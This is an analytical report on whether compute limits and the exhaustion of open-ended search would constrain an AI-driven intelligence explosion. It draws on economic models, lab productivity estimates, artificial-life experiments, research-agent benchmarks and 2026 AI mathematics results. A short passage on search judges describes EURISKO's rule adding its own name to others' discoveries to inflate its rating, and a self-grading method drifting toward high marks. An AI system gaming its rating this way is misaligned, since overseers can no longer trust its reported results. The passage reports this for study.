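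Mathematicians can occasionally prove where a limit lies. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, 2026) describes an AI-generated proof, released by OpenAI on 24 November, that multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices can be done in about n^2.25 steps but not in substantially fewer. Decades of earlier work had lowered the exponent from 3, for the method taught in schools, to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. For matrices with 10,000 rows, n³ is a thousand times as large as n^2.25, but methods with low exponents usually have overheads that cancel the saving at practical sizes. Training a neural network consists largely of matrix multiplications, so the proof limits one part of it. But it doesn't limit how few multiplications a model needs to learn something, and better architectures, training algorithms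 and data can all reduce that number.

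## Whether computing power for experiments sets the pace

In the growth model, only research labour varies, but AI researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Suppose a company has enough research compute for ten tests a day and a thousand AI researchers who each have one idea a day. Each day it tests ten ideas and adds 990 to the queue. If the researchers become ten times as fast, the queue just grows faster, unless they use the extra time to work out which ideas are most worth testing.

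Smaller tests would shorten the queue, but some ideas show their benefits only in large models. Epoch AI gives the example of multi-query attention, a change that reduces the memory a language model needs for relating words to one another. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mainly on small models, where memory wasn't a problem, so its benefits weren't obvious. It became crucial as models grew, and large models such as PaLM and Falcon used it. Researchers could have calculated the memory saving in advance, but they would have had to train a large model with the change to find out whether it still worked as well.

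### Substitutes and complements

Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one can readily make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it can't. Two formulas illustrate how much the distinction matters for AI research. In both, progress, labour and compute all start at 1.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt uses the first in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

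progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Ten times the labour on the same compute gives 10^0.55, or about 3.5, times the progress. Another tenfold increase multiplies progress by about 3.5 again, so under this formula extra labour always helps, but less than proportionally. Greenblatt uses "labour" to mean how fast the staff work. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less than making everyone ten times as fast. He is unsure of the exponents and finds anything from 0.3 to 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible, so ten times the labour could multiply progress by between 2 and 5. He trusts the formula only for increases of less than about thirtyfold.

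The second formula is the harmonic mean of the two inputs:

progress = 2 / (1/labour + 1/compute)

If a project spends half its time on thinking and half on waiting for experiments, ten times the labour would give only 1.8 times the progress, and unlimited labour would give 2. As in Amdahl's law, speeding up the thinking doesn't shorten the experiments.

Both formulas are close to members of one family:

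progress = (½ · labour^ρ + ½ · compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Setting ρ to −1 gives the harmonic mean. As ρ approaches 0, the formula approaches labour^0.5 × compute^0.5, which is nearly Greenblatt's. Economists usually describe these formulas by their elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If staff become 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs will use about σ per cent more compute per employee. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

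| Labour, on fixed compute | σ = 0.5 (harmonic mean) | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 (Greenblatt's exponents) | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 6.0 | 13 | 30 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 10 | 45 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 32 | no limit | no limit |

The column for 0.83 comes from Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which points out that under this formula even an unlimited supply of AI researchers, however capable, would speed up software progress only about thirtyfold. That would still fit a decade of progress into four months. So we need to know how strongly labour and compute complement each other, because if they do so only weakly, progress could accelerate enormously before approaching the ceiling.

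The last three columns are also hard to tell apart at ten times the labour, though they differ by a factor of 25 at a thousand times. We therefore can't learn much from experience with today's AI about what a fully automated company could do.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that if σ is below 1, fixed hardware puts a ceiling on research effort. Growth could then keep accelerating only if ideas got easier to find, and in that case a fixed number of human researchers would be enough to cause an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

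If σ is exactly 1, an explosion is possible but harder than the growth model suggests. With Greenblatt's exponents, doubling labour multiplies research effort by only 2^0.55. An explosion would then require a returns ratio above 1/0.55, or about 1.8, measured against staff and compute together. Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate of 1 was measured this way, so it would be well below that threshold, unless better software also let experiments use less compute.

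### Evidence from what companies buy

Whitfill and Wu then tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper over those years while wages rose. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, that suggests compute and staff are substitutes. For example, if the price of staff relative to compute doubles and compute per employee rises fourfold, σ is 2.

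The data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Headcounts came from the business database PitchBook, which doesn't separate researchers from other staff. Wages came from financial statements where these existed, and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites. The price of compute was the rental price of the chips each company had probably been using.

They estimated σ in two ways. The first measures research compute in raw operations. The second measures it by how many experiments the company could run at close to the scale of its largest models, on the assumption that larger models require larger experiments.

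| Data | σ, counting raw compute | σ, counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The first method suggests that labour and compute are strong substitutes, while the second suggests that they are almost perfect complements. The second method's estimate of σ is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the lowest value the model allows. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

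The two methods give different results because they price compute differently. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. One method uses the price of a raw operation, which was falling relative to the cost of staff. By that measure, companies were shifting towards the input that was getting cheaper, as buyers do when one input can replace another. The other method uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages because frontier models grew faster than chips got cheaper. Compute then took a growing share of spending even as it got more expensive, which suggests companies couldn't do without it.

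Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. A different ratio wouldn't affect the estimates as long as it was constant, but if it changed over time, both could be wrong. The second could be badly wrong, because it is meant to compare staff with near-frontier experiments, and a fixed ratio means that the number of those experiments never varies.

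Wu later helped gather better figures. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final training runs of released models made up 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. For the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3 and 22.6 per cent over slightly later periods. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ratio, because the rest of the spending includes generating synthetic data and training unreleased models. But they make it doubtful that one ratio fits every company and year.

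The first estimate is fragile too. Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check, but when they calculated compute prices differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which changes the result from substitutes to complements. That is a large drop, although 0.89 differs little from 1 in practice, since with equal weights it puts the ceiling at more than 300 times the current pace.

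Whitfill has also pointed out that σ may not stay constant. If it fell below 1 as AI labour multiplied, an explosion could run for a while and then die out. The study can't test this, because none of the four companies ever had a thousand times as much labour for the same amount of compute.

Anthropic's own estimate implies a far larger role for compute than Redwood Research's. In the system card for its model Mythos Preview, the company mentioned a fourfold productivity gain and estimated that doubling overall progress would take a gain roughly ten times as large, or about fortyfold. According to Redwood, a gain of about 5.3 should be enough. This assumes that better methods account for two thirds of AI progress and larger training runs for the rest, so methods have to improve 2.5 times as fast for the total to double. If that took a fortyfold gain, the exponent on labour in Greenblatt's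 formula would be only about 0.25. When METR later found that Anthropic's pace had doubled, polls of its staff showed a reported gain of about 12. The polls are very loose evidence, but they fit Redwood's 5.3 better than Anthropic's 40.

### Getting more from the same machines

People who expect an explosion reply that better researchers would need less compute for each discovery, for example by learning more from small experiments. If a run at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the full-size result, the compute for one full-scale experiment is enough for a thousand small ones. Whitfill and Wu include this in their model but note that it doesn't change the conditions for an explosion if AI is no better at such predictions than people are. AI would have to keep getting better at them to remove the bottleneck rather than just raise the starting pace. There is a little evidence that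 small tests can work, since ShinkaEvolve's training penalty, found in a small model, also helped in one about five times as large, though that is far short of a thousandfold difference.

Better researchers could also choose their experiments more carefully. An AI that understood why earlier ideas had failed could skip similar ones, and it could catch a bug before it wasted a week of computing. In the queue example, researchers who could pick the ten best of a thousand ideas would make much faster progress than if they picked ten at random. If we count experiments by number, the harmonic mean leaves this out because it treats every experiment as equally useful.

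Some gains could come from using the chips better. Denain and Wu note that research runs usually keep chips less busy than final training runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. For the Chinese companies' pre-training, they assume chips do 15 to 35 per cent of the calculations they theoretically could. If an AI could raise that from 25 to 50 per cent, a company could run twice as many experiments. But this source of progress runs out quickly, since even perfect use would only double the number again.

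The most promising reply is that a better training method that halves the compute needed for a model of a given ability also halves the compute needed for experiments on models of that ability. Software improvements would then increase both inputs, since fixed hardware could run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments. Under both formulas, doubling labour and compute together doubles progress, so there would be no bottleneck however strongly the inputs complement each other.

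Whether more efficient training lets a company run more experiments depends on which models the experiments have to resemble. If a discovery needs tests on models as capable as last year's best, those tests take less and less computing power. But a company that becomes more efficient will use all its chips to train a better model, rather than fewer chips to train the same one. If the next discovery needs tests at the scale of that new model, the company can run no more of them than before.

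Epoch AI has evidence for the less hopeful possibility. Much of the measured gain in training efficiency may come from a few changes, such as multi-query attention, that help more as models get larger. Small tests would tend to undervalue these changes. This resembles the deceptive searches in Stanley's experiments, where selecting by score discarded the steps that mattered most later. Fixed hardware would also be new for the field, because in the past companies could usually expect a much larger model to show which ideas had been undervalued.

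### How much compute helped Anthropic

METR's report gives this disagreement some practical importance. METR attributed about 80 per cent of Anthropic's acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It didn't rule out faster growth in research compute, which Tadepalli thinks explains much of the acceleration. His calculation uses Greenblatt's formula:

1. AI makes researchers K times as productive, so they produce K times as many ideas ready for testing.
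2. Chips for testing those ideas are now worth more to the company, so it increases research compute K-fold as well.
3. Progress rises by K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K. AI's direct help supplies 55 per cent of the increase (measured in doublings) and extra compute supplies 45 per cent.
4. Applied to METR's 80 per cent, this split gives AI 44 per cent of the acceleration and research compute 36 per cent. Other causes account for the remaining 20.

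If the pace of research doubled, AI's direct help would have multiplied it by 1.36, extra research compute by 1.28, and everything else by 1.15. Without the extra compute, AI's help would have made research only about a third faster.

The second step is the main assumption. Tadepalli infers the growth in research compute from Anthropic's incentives, not from figures for what it used. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of his post, describes the objections he considers. The calculation assumes that each additional chip costs the same as the last, although a company may have to take chips away from training or from paying customers. If the cost of extra compute rises quickly, Anthropic would buy less of it, and AI would account for more of the acceleration. The cost of an additional chip would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling of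 research compute for AI to keep its 80 per cent share and compute to supply the other 20.

Anthropic may also have been slow to respond. With AI at 80 per cent and compute at 20, researchers who became four times as productive would have received only about 50 per cent more compute, instead of four times as much. Tadepalli would be "shocked" if frontier companies weren't constantly reconsidering how they divide their compute. That seems a fair guess about companies whose largest expense is chips, but companies that want more compute can't always get it.

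Spending figures are consistent with his assumption but don't confirm it. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This includes the cost of serving customers, which may account for most of the increase. Steady fourfold annual growth also wouldn't explain an acceleration, because it was already contributing to the old pace. For the explanation to hold, research compute must have started to grow faster than before. Anthropic now publishes measurements of how it allocates compute, and a few years of these figures would allow a direct test of Tadepalli's explanation.

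His result also depends on the exponent for labour. AI's share is 80 per cent multiplied by that exponent, so it stays below half only if the exponent is below 0.625. At the top of Greenblatt's range, 0.7, AI's share would be 56 per cent. Spending patterns suggest a lower exponent, since a company that spends sensibly should divide its money between staff and compute in proportion to what each contributes. Whitfill cites a report that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. That implies an exponent of about 0.41 and reduces AI's share to 33 per cent, though one year at one company is weak evidence for an exact number.

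Tadepalli and METR may agree about what happened. If Anthropic added the research compute only because AI had given researchers more ideas to test, neither gain would have occurred without AI, so AI could reasonably get credit for both. But the 80 per cent figure would then include help from chips that had to be manufactured. That figure is the better guide to the next year or two if Anthropic can keep adding research compute. The 44 per cent figure is the relevant one for an explosion on fixed hardware. It would imply a loop about 0.26 times as strong as it needs to be to sustain itself, compared with 0.41 when AI gets all the credit.

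The same correction applies to Cotra's calculation. She concluded that researchers must be working 4 to 9 times as fast because she assumed that compute for experiments had kept growing at its old rate. If it had instead grown in step with AI's help, a speed-up of 2 to 3 times would be enough, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic's models would then be helping each researcher much less than she believes.

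If research compute matters this much, restricting it should slow an explosion. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies move chips from improving AI to safety research and serving customers. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They expect an explosion, so on their view compute affects when it happens more than whether it does.

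### Chips, data and physical experiments

An AI company that wants more compute than it can save through better software has to buy chips. Epoch AI found that the leading companies probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, so for now Anthropic and OpenAI can expand faster than the world's supply grows by taking a larger share of it. Once they have most of it, their growth will depend on how fast factories can make more chips. Spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI thinks a further acceleration would require dramatic economic changes.

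A shortage of research compute could therefore appear late. METR expected no important bottleneck over the next year, which is plausible while Anthropic can still outbid other users for chips. But the company might run short a few years later, just when AI labour is growing fastest.

Data is another separate input in the model by Cunningham and colleagues. Epoch AI thinks most of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better data, so data may matter more than measurements of software progress suggest. Software can produce some kinds of data by itself, such as solutions to mathematics problems that a program can check. For other kinds, such as records of how a new material behaves after five years outdoors or what customers do when a price changes, it has to wait for these things to happen or rely on a simulation.

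AI research needs few physical experiments outside chipmaking, so an intelligence explosion could begin without them. Other sciences depend on them much more. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) shows that AI's effect on a field depends on three things: the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. He applies this to fields from cancer drugs to software design. Even if an AI could design every promising drug in a day, doctors might still have to follow patients for years to find out which drugs worked.

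## Whether automated search keeps finding things worth finding

Millions of AI researchers with ample computing power would achieve little if they ran out of worthwhile things to try. Most open-ended programs have this problem, in that they produce surprises for a while and then only variations on earlier results.

### Digital life that levelled off

In 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray wrote an 80-instruction program that did nothing but copy itself. He released it into a system called Tierra, where its copies competed for memory and processing time and occasionally changed at random. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes how these programs evolved into parasites and then hyper-parasites. The parasites had about 45 instructions, because they had lost the ones for copying and ran a neighbour's instead. The hyper-parasites captured the parasites'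 processing time and used it to copy themselves.

Nobody designed what evolved in Tierra, but new developments eventually stopped appearing. Russell Standish (2003), in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, measured the complexity of Tierra's programs during a run in which longer programs had no disadvantage. The programs got longer but no more complex. One plausible reason is that Tierra offered programs few ways to survive and reproduce. A program could copy itself faster or exploit its neighbours, and evolution soon found short programs that did both well.

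Avida, a later system, gives programs more to do by rewarding logical operations on numbers with extra processing time. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features*, rewarded nine operations, with larger rewards for harder ones. The hardest, EQU, which compares two binary numbers digit by digit, evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When they rewarded only EQU, it evolved in none of 50. In the line of descent they traced most closely, some mutations leading to EQU were harmful when they first appeared.

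This is good evidence that complex abilities need stepping stones, but here people chose the stepping stones. A program that could perform all nine operations could gain only by becoming more efficient. Avida's users can add more tasks, but only ones they have thought of.

### Obstacle courses that grow with the walkers

POET, short for Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, was an attempt to have the program think of the tasks. Wang, Lehman, Clune and Stanley built it in 2019 for simulated two-legged walkers. It keeps a collection of pairs, each consisting of an obstacle course and a neural network that is learning to cross it, and repeats these steps:

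1. It trains each network on its own course.
2. It makes altered copies of courses whose walkers are doing well.
3. It discards new courses that are too easy or too hard for the current walkers, and prefers those least like earlier courses.
4. It tries walkers on each other's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, the visitor takes over.

The last step lets training on one course serve as a stepping stone to better performance on another. For example, one walker had learned to cross flat ground on one knee. POET moved it to a course with stumps, where it had to learn to stand up. When POET moved it back to the flat course, it walked better than before. POET also produced walkers that could cross very difficult courses on which direct training failed.

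POET could vary only a few features, such as the width of gaps, the height of stumps and the roughness of the ground, so its new courses soon became mixtures of familiar obstacles. In *Enhanced POET* (2020), Wang, Lehman and colleagues used small neural networks like Picbreeder's to generate the landscape instead. The number of new courses that the original both invented and solved levelled off, while the new version's count was still rising when the runs ended. But the new version could still invent only landscapes to walk across, so it would never produce an obstacle such as a door, however long it ran.

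### Too many ways to be different

A richer world also contains more that isn't worth finding, so richness by itself doesn't ensure that a search keeps finding worthwhile things. When Lehman and Stanley removed two walls from their hard maze, novelty search nearly always failed to solve it, because robots could keep finding new places outside the maze.

The number of behaviours a search program can tell apart grows very fast with the detail in which it describes them. Suppose it records two numbers about each robot and distinguishes ten values of each. That gives 100 kinds of behaviour, which 250,000 attempts are enough to explore thoroughly. If it records ten numbers, there are ten billion kinds, and the same number of attempts covers at most 0.0025 per cent of them. Nearly every attempt is then new, so the program can no longer use novelty to decide where to look.

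Recording fewer numbers would help, but someone has to decide which ones matter. Lehman and Stanley made that choice for the maze. Ray's rules, Avida's list of operations and POET's obstacles also came from people who had some idea of what might be interesting. A program that runs without such help needs its own way to judge what is interesting.

### Asking a language model what is interesting

If language models have absorbed people's sense of what is interesting, as Hughes and colleagues hope, perhaps they could be used to judge what is worth exploring. Zhang, Lehman, Stanley, Clune and colleagues tried this in *OMNI* (2023), using a language model to help choose which tasks an agent should practise in a simulated world.

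OMNI, a method for choosing which tasks an AI agent should practise, first measures how much the agent's success at each task has changed recently. This filters out tasks the agent has already mastered and tasks it can't learn yet, but leaves endless dull ones, such as collecting six pieces of wood after learning to collect five. OMNI therefore also gives a language model a list of tasks the agent can do well and asks which of the others would be interesting next. In a simplified version of Minecraft, agents trained this way learned more of the worthwhile tasks than agents that practised at random or used only the first filter.

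The researchers had added many of the dull tasks themselves, so the experiment mainly shows that a language model can recognise dullness that is obvious to people. Recognising the value of something nobody has seen before is harder. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that AI researchers didn't see the potential of deep neural networks for many years. A model that learned to judge ideas from the papers of those years would probably have rejected deep neural networks too.

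A search can also earn high ratings without finding anything good. An early case is EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat built in 1981 to invent and rate its own rules of thumb. It won a national war-game tournament two years running. But according to Huxiu, one of its rules discovered nothing and added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something, so its rating soon rose almost to the maximum. In Meta-Rewarding, a much later method, a language model grades its own answers and then grades its own grading, and its grading gradually drifted towards high marks.

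Keeping the judge out of the search's reach, as Huxiu recommends, prevents the kind of cheating EURISKO's rule did, but the search can still learn which phrases earn high scores. A judge that never changes will also judge poorly once the search produces things unlike anything in the judge's training.

Even an honest judge can narrow a search if it always favors the same kinds of results. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all the answers described time as a river or a weaver, and most chose the river. Picbreeder's hundreds of users liked different things, so a picture that one user found dull could be another's starting point, but a million copies of one language model might all discard it.

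### How good are AI's research ideas?

In 2024, language models' research ideas already seemed more novel than experts' ideas. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto had 49 experts in language processing each write up an idea, and had a language model write ideas on the same topics. 79 experts then reviewed the ideas without knowing which were the model's. On a scale from 1 to 10, the reviewers rated the model's ideas 5.6 for novelty on average and the experts' ideas 4.8.

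But the model soon repeated itself, and only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas it produced on a topic were distinct. The researchers also could not rely on AI to pick the best ideas. Their best AI judge agreed with human reviewers in 53 per cent of comparisons, where guessing would give 50. The human reviewers agreed with one another in only 56 per cent, so judging ideas at this stage is hard for people as well.

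A year later, in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same team tested how the ideas turned out by randomly assigning each of 43 researchers an idea from either an expert or an AI. Each researcher spent over 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper, which other specialists reviewed blind. Scores for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality fell much more for the AI's ideas than for the experts'. This erased the AI's advantage, and the experts' ideas scored higher on several measures.

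Some of the ideas that first seemed novel may also have been borrowed. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 AI-written research proposals and papers. The experts judged that 24 per cent paraphrased existing work or took a substantial part of their method from it. Reviewers don't usually start by looking for plagiarism, so they could easily mistake an unfamiliar idea for a new one.

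The models in these experiments are now out of date. A more recent study, *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026), also let the AI learn from the results of testing its ideas, which the earlier ones didn't. Its system implements a model's ideas and tests them on real chips. In ten rounds, an evolutionary search that showed the model earlier results cut the time needed to train a small language model to a given standard from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes. That is a large gain for so few rounds, but most models soon stopped finding improvements.

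The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train the model on the results of its ideas. This raised the average quality of the ideas but not the quality of the best ones, because the model settled on a few simple, reliable changes. This kind of training could make AI researchers more dependable but less useful to a company that needs one breakthrough, since a breakthrough depends on the best idea rather than the average one.

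### Agents that tune the run

In other experiments, agents start with an existing method and try to improve it. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains ten research projects, each with a different kind of training algorithm. For each project, an agent had four hours on one chip to improve the algorithm. The researchers then ran the agent's code from scratch for up to twelve hours and graded the resulting model on a test the agent could not run.

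A score of 0 represents a model with no knowledge of the task, 0.1 matches the original algorithm, and 1 is a perfect result. Six AI systems made 290 attempts at various settings and averaged 0.166. The best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. In 124 attempts, the agent scored below 0.1, meaning it made the project worse or produced nothing usable.

Another language model read the submissions and classified the changes. Of the 263 submissions with changes it could classify, 141 changed only how the training was run, for instance its length, its learning rate or which saved version to keep. The other 122 changed how the model learns, for instance by altering the loss it minimises, the rule for updating its weights or the data it trains on. These 122 averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the rest.

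How often agents changed the learning depended heavily on how much reasoning their settings allowed.

| Reasoning effort | Submissions that changed how the model learns | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None (OpenAI's models only) | 8% | 0.09 |
| Low | 39% | 0.15 |
| Medium | 33% | 0.16 |
| High | 49% | 0.20 |
| Extra high | 65% | 0.16 |
| Maximum | 64% | 0.20 |

Chi and colleagues conclude that more effort mostly gives agents the "nerve" to change the algorithm. The table only partly supports this, since the average fell between high and extra high effort even though more agents changed the learning algorithm. The whole fall comes from one task, in which an agent plays a puzzle over many turns and a few successes can move the average a long way.

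The original algorithm for that task used reinforcement learning. Agents with a perfect score instead generated puzzles, worked out the best move in each position and trained the model to copy those moves. This was clever, but learning by imitation is an old technique, and it works here because a program can calculate the right answers. In another project, an agent added two rounds of a well-known training method to a procedure for removing weights from a finished model. These successful agents changed the task instead of tuning it, but they did not invent a new way to learn.

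The deadline may be part of the explanation. Changing the learning rate takes minutes and usually does little harm, while a new learning rule may need a lot of work before it performs well. A sensible human researcher with four hours might also keep the existing rule. Chi and colleagues didn't test people, so the benchmark can't show that agents are more cautious than people. But companies also reward results delivered by a deadline, and a loop of agents that mostly tune existing methods would get diminishing returns from each one.

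### Thirty-two famous problems

AI's success on famous open problems in mathematics in 2026 suggests that it can do more than quickly tune other people's methods. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. In the six months before December, mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859.

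Only about a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems were counterexamples, which AI might find by trying a huge number of cases. Counterexamples made up a slightly larger share of human results over the past decade. The rest of AI's results needed an argument that covers every case.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found a similar share in OpenAI's release of 6 October, where 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples. OpenAI had given a model about 4,000 problems. The model fully solved roughly 6 per cent of them and special cases of a few more. Each result took an average of about three hours of computing on an ordinary subscription service. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the results, but has no doubt that people could do many new things with the ideas once they understood them.

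Many of the ideas were new uses of old ones. One of the biggest results in the release proved that the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, cannot lie in a large region where nobody had been able to rule them out. According to Leech and colleagues, the paper on this result describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised a trick of his own in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Such a transfer is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis that training leaves a model unable to carry a principle from one subject to another. The trick also helped lead to results that Sauer had never thought of.

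Some of AI's results have already become stepping stones to further results. OpenAI's model showed that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in fractions, and its proof depends on two other new results from the same release. In May an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. Within a week, human researchers had adapted its technique to disprove another major conjecture, as The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports.

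### Records from a twenty-year-old technique

The search for elliptic curves of high rank went differently. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + Ax + B. Drawing straight lines through a few known solutions in fractions produces more of them. The rank is roughly the number of independent starting solutions needed to produce all the solutions in fractions. Mathematicians don't know whether ranks have a limit.

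Noam Elkies found an elliptic curve of rank at least 28 in 2006. The next record came 18 years later, when he and Zev Klagsbrun found one of rank at least 29. The Simons Collaboration's *Record breaking elliptic curve!* (2024) explains that they searched the same surface that produced the 2006 curve. The surface gave them 17 independent points to start with, and the search found 12 more.

In August 2026 Alpöge and the cryptographer Ava Howell used Claude to find curves of rank at least 30 and 31, three days apart. Bischoff notes in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that both know the field well and that their prompt was fairly simple. By November the record was 32, which *Rank ≥ 32* (2026) credits to Elkies, Klagsbrun and Li. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) reports that the AI-assisted records relied on the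 technique Elkies pioneered in 2006.

Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over ℚ of Large Rank* had set rank 30 as a challenge in the hope that an AI would need "a useful new idea" to reach it. A better search with the old technique was enough, because the challenge required only a curve and 30 independent points. The question that interests mathematicians, whether ranks can grow without limit, is still open. These records are the year's clearest example of AI reaching a named objective without the discovery that people had hoped it would bring.

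### Proofs that a program can check

Mathematics suits AI partly because a program can check the answer. Lean, a proof checker, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before it. Leech and colleagues report that 42 per cent of the October results came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI withdrew three of its proofs within days and repaired fourteen others.

Checking a proof by computer used to be extremely slow, because someone had to spell out every detail. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that in September a swarm of Anthropic's agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of checkable code in 11 days, and that by November the company could do the same work in 30 hours. A model can therefore try a long argument, learn exactly where it fails and try again, without a mathematician reading any of it.

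Lean can't check whether a theorem is worth proving, or even whether it is the one someone meant to prove. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question. This can be easy, as with the result about the zeta function, whose formal statement is nine lines long.

A few parts of AI research resemble mathematics in that a program can check the results. For example, it can test whether a faster low-level routine gives the same output as the old one, and measure the time saved. But a proposed training method needs an experiment, and a successful experiment shows only that the method worked for that model at that size. It can take decades to find out whether a whole line of research will produce anything useful. AI's success in mathematics is therefore a better guide to how well it could improve routines and algorithms than to how well it could choose a new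 approach to learning.

### Whether this counts against Stanley

Stanley argues that ambitious objectives can't be reached by aiming at them, because nobody recognises the stepping stones in advance. But people and AI reached the Riemann hypothesis by aiming at it, though it was as ambitious an objective as any in mathematics.

He could reply that his theory allows for aiming at something close, and that the stepping stones here were already in place. Mathematicians had spent more than 160 years producing ideas, many for unrelated reasons, and AI took the last few steps. This reply is partly right, but it makes the theory much less useful, because experts couldn't tell that these problems were close. Tim Santens, another of the mathematicians who wrote to Proofs and Prompts, had considered the zeta result "complete science fiction". If we learn how close a goal was only after someone reaches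 it, we can't use the theory to predict which goals an AI will fail to reach.

The proofs also show that models have some skill at finding stepping stones. Lehman and Stanley's robots got a score for every attempt, and the score led them into dead ends. An unfinished proof has no reliable score of that kind, so to complete a long one, a model has to judge which intermediate results are worth pursuing before it knows whether they will help.

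On the other hand, OpenAI's method had something in common with open-ended search. The company tried thousands of theorems and published whatever worked, so it didn't need to know beforehand which ones were within reach. Each attempt had an objective, but almost no single attempt had to succeed.

The mathematical results of 2026 are therefore evidence against the strongest version of Stanley's claim, that no great discovery can be reached by aiming for it. They are much weaker evidence against his view that choosing what to look for is the harder skill, because people had posed the problems and, by writing about some more than others, ranked them by interest. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) traces AI's greatest successes up to August to questions posed by one mathematician, Paul Erdős. Epoch AI still relies on mathematicians' opinions to decide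 how significant its own challenge problems are, as its *About FrontierMath* explains.

Some of the most valuable work in mathematics doesn't start from a stated problem. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, describes one of his own best theorems as "shockingly easy to prove" once the preliminaries are right. The hard part was finding the definitions that made it easy, which wouldn't have appeared on any list of open problems. AI may well be able to do this kind of work, but a count of solved problems wouldn't show it. The more direct evidence so far, such as the AI-designed evaluations that METR's researchers found useless, is discouraging.

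The difference will matter more as the stated problems run out. Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), warns that AI is now mining good open problems like a non-renewable resource. He adds that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can set off a rush of AI attempts, which gives mathematicians a reason to keep promising directions to themselves. If they do, AI systems that depend on people for their questions will have fewer good ones to work on.

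## How open-ended research would shape the speed and course of an explosion

A search can keep finding worthwhile things but find them too slowly for an explosion. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which Forethought published on 28 August 2026, shows how much depends on the time each round of improvement takes. Ord doesn't discuss open-ended search there, but his main theorem helps identify which features of such a search would matter.

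### Rounds that keep getting shorter

In the continuous growth model, every gain takes effect immediately. In practice, AI improves in rounds, because a better system must be ready before it can help build the next one. The length of a round is the generation time. An agent can rewrite its own harness in seconds, while better pre-training takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking technology could take decades.

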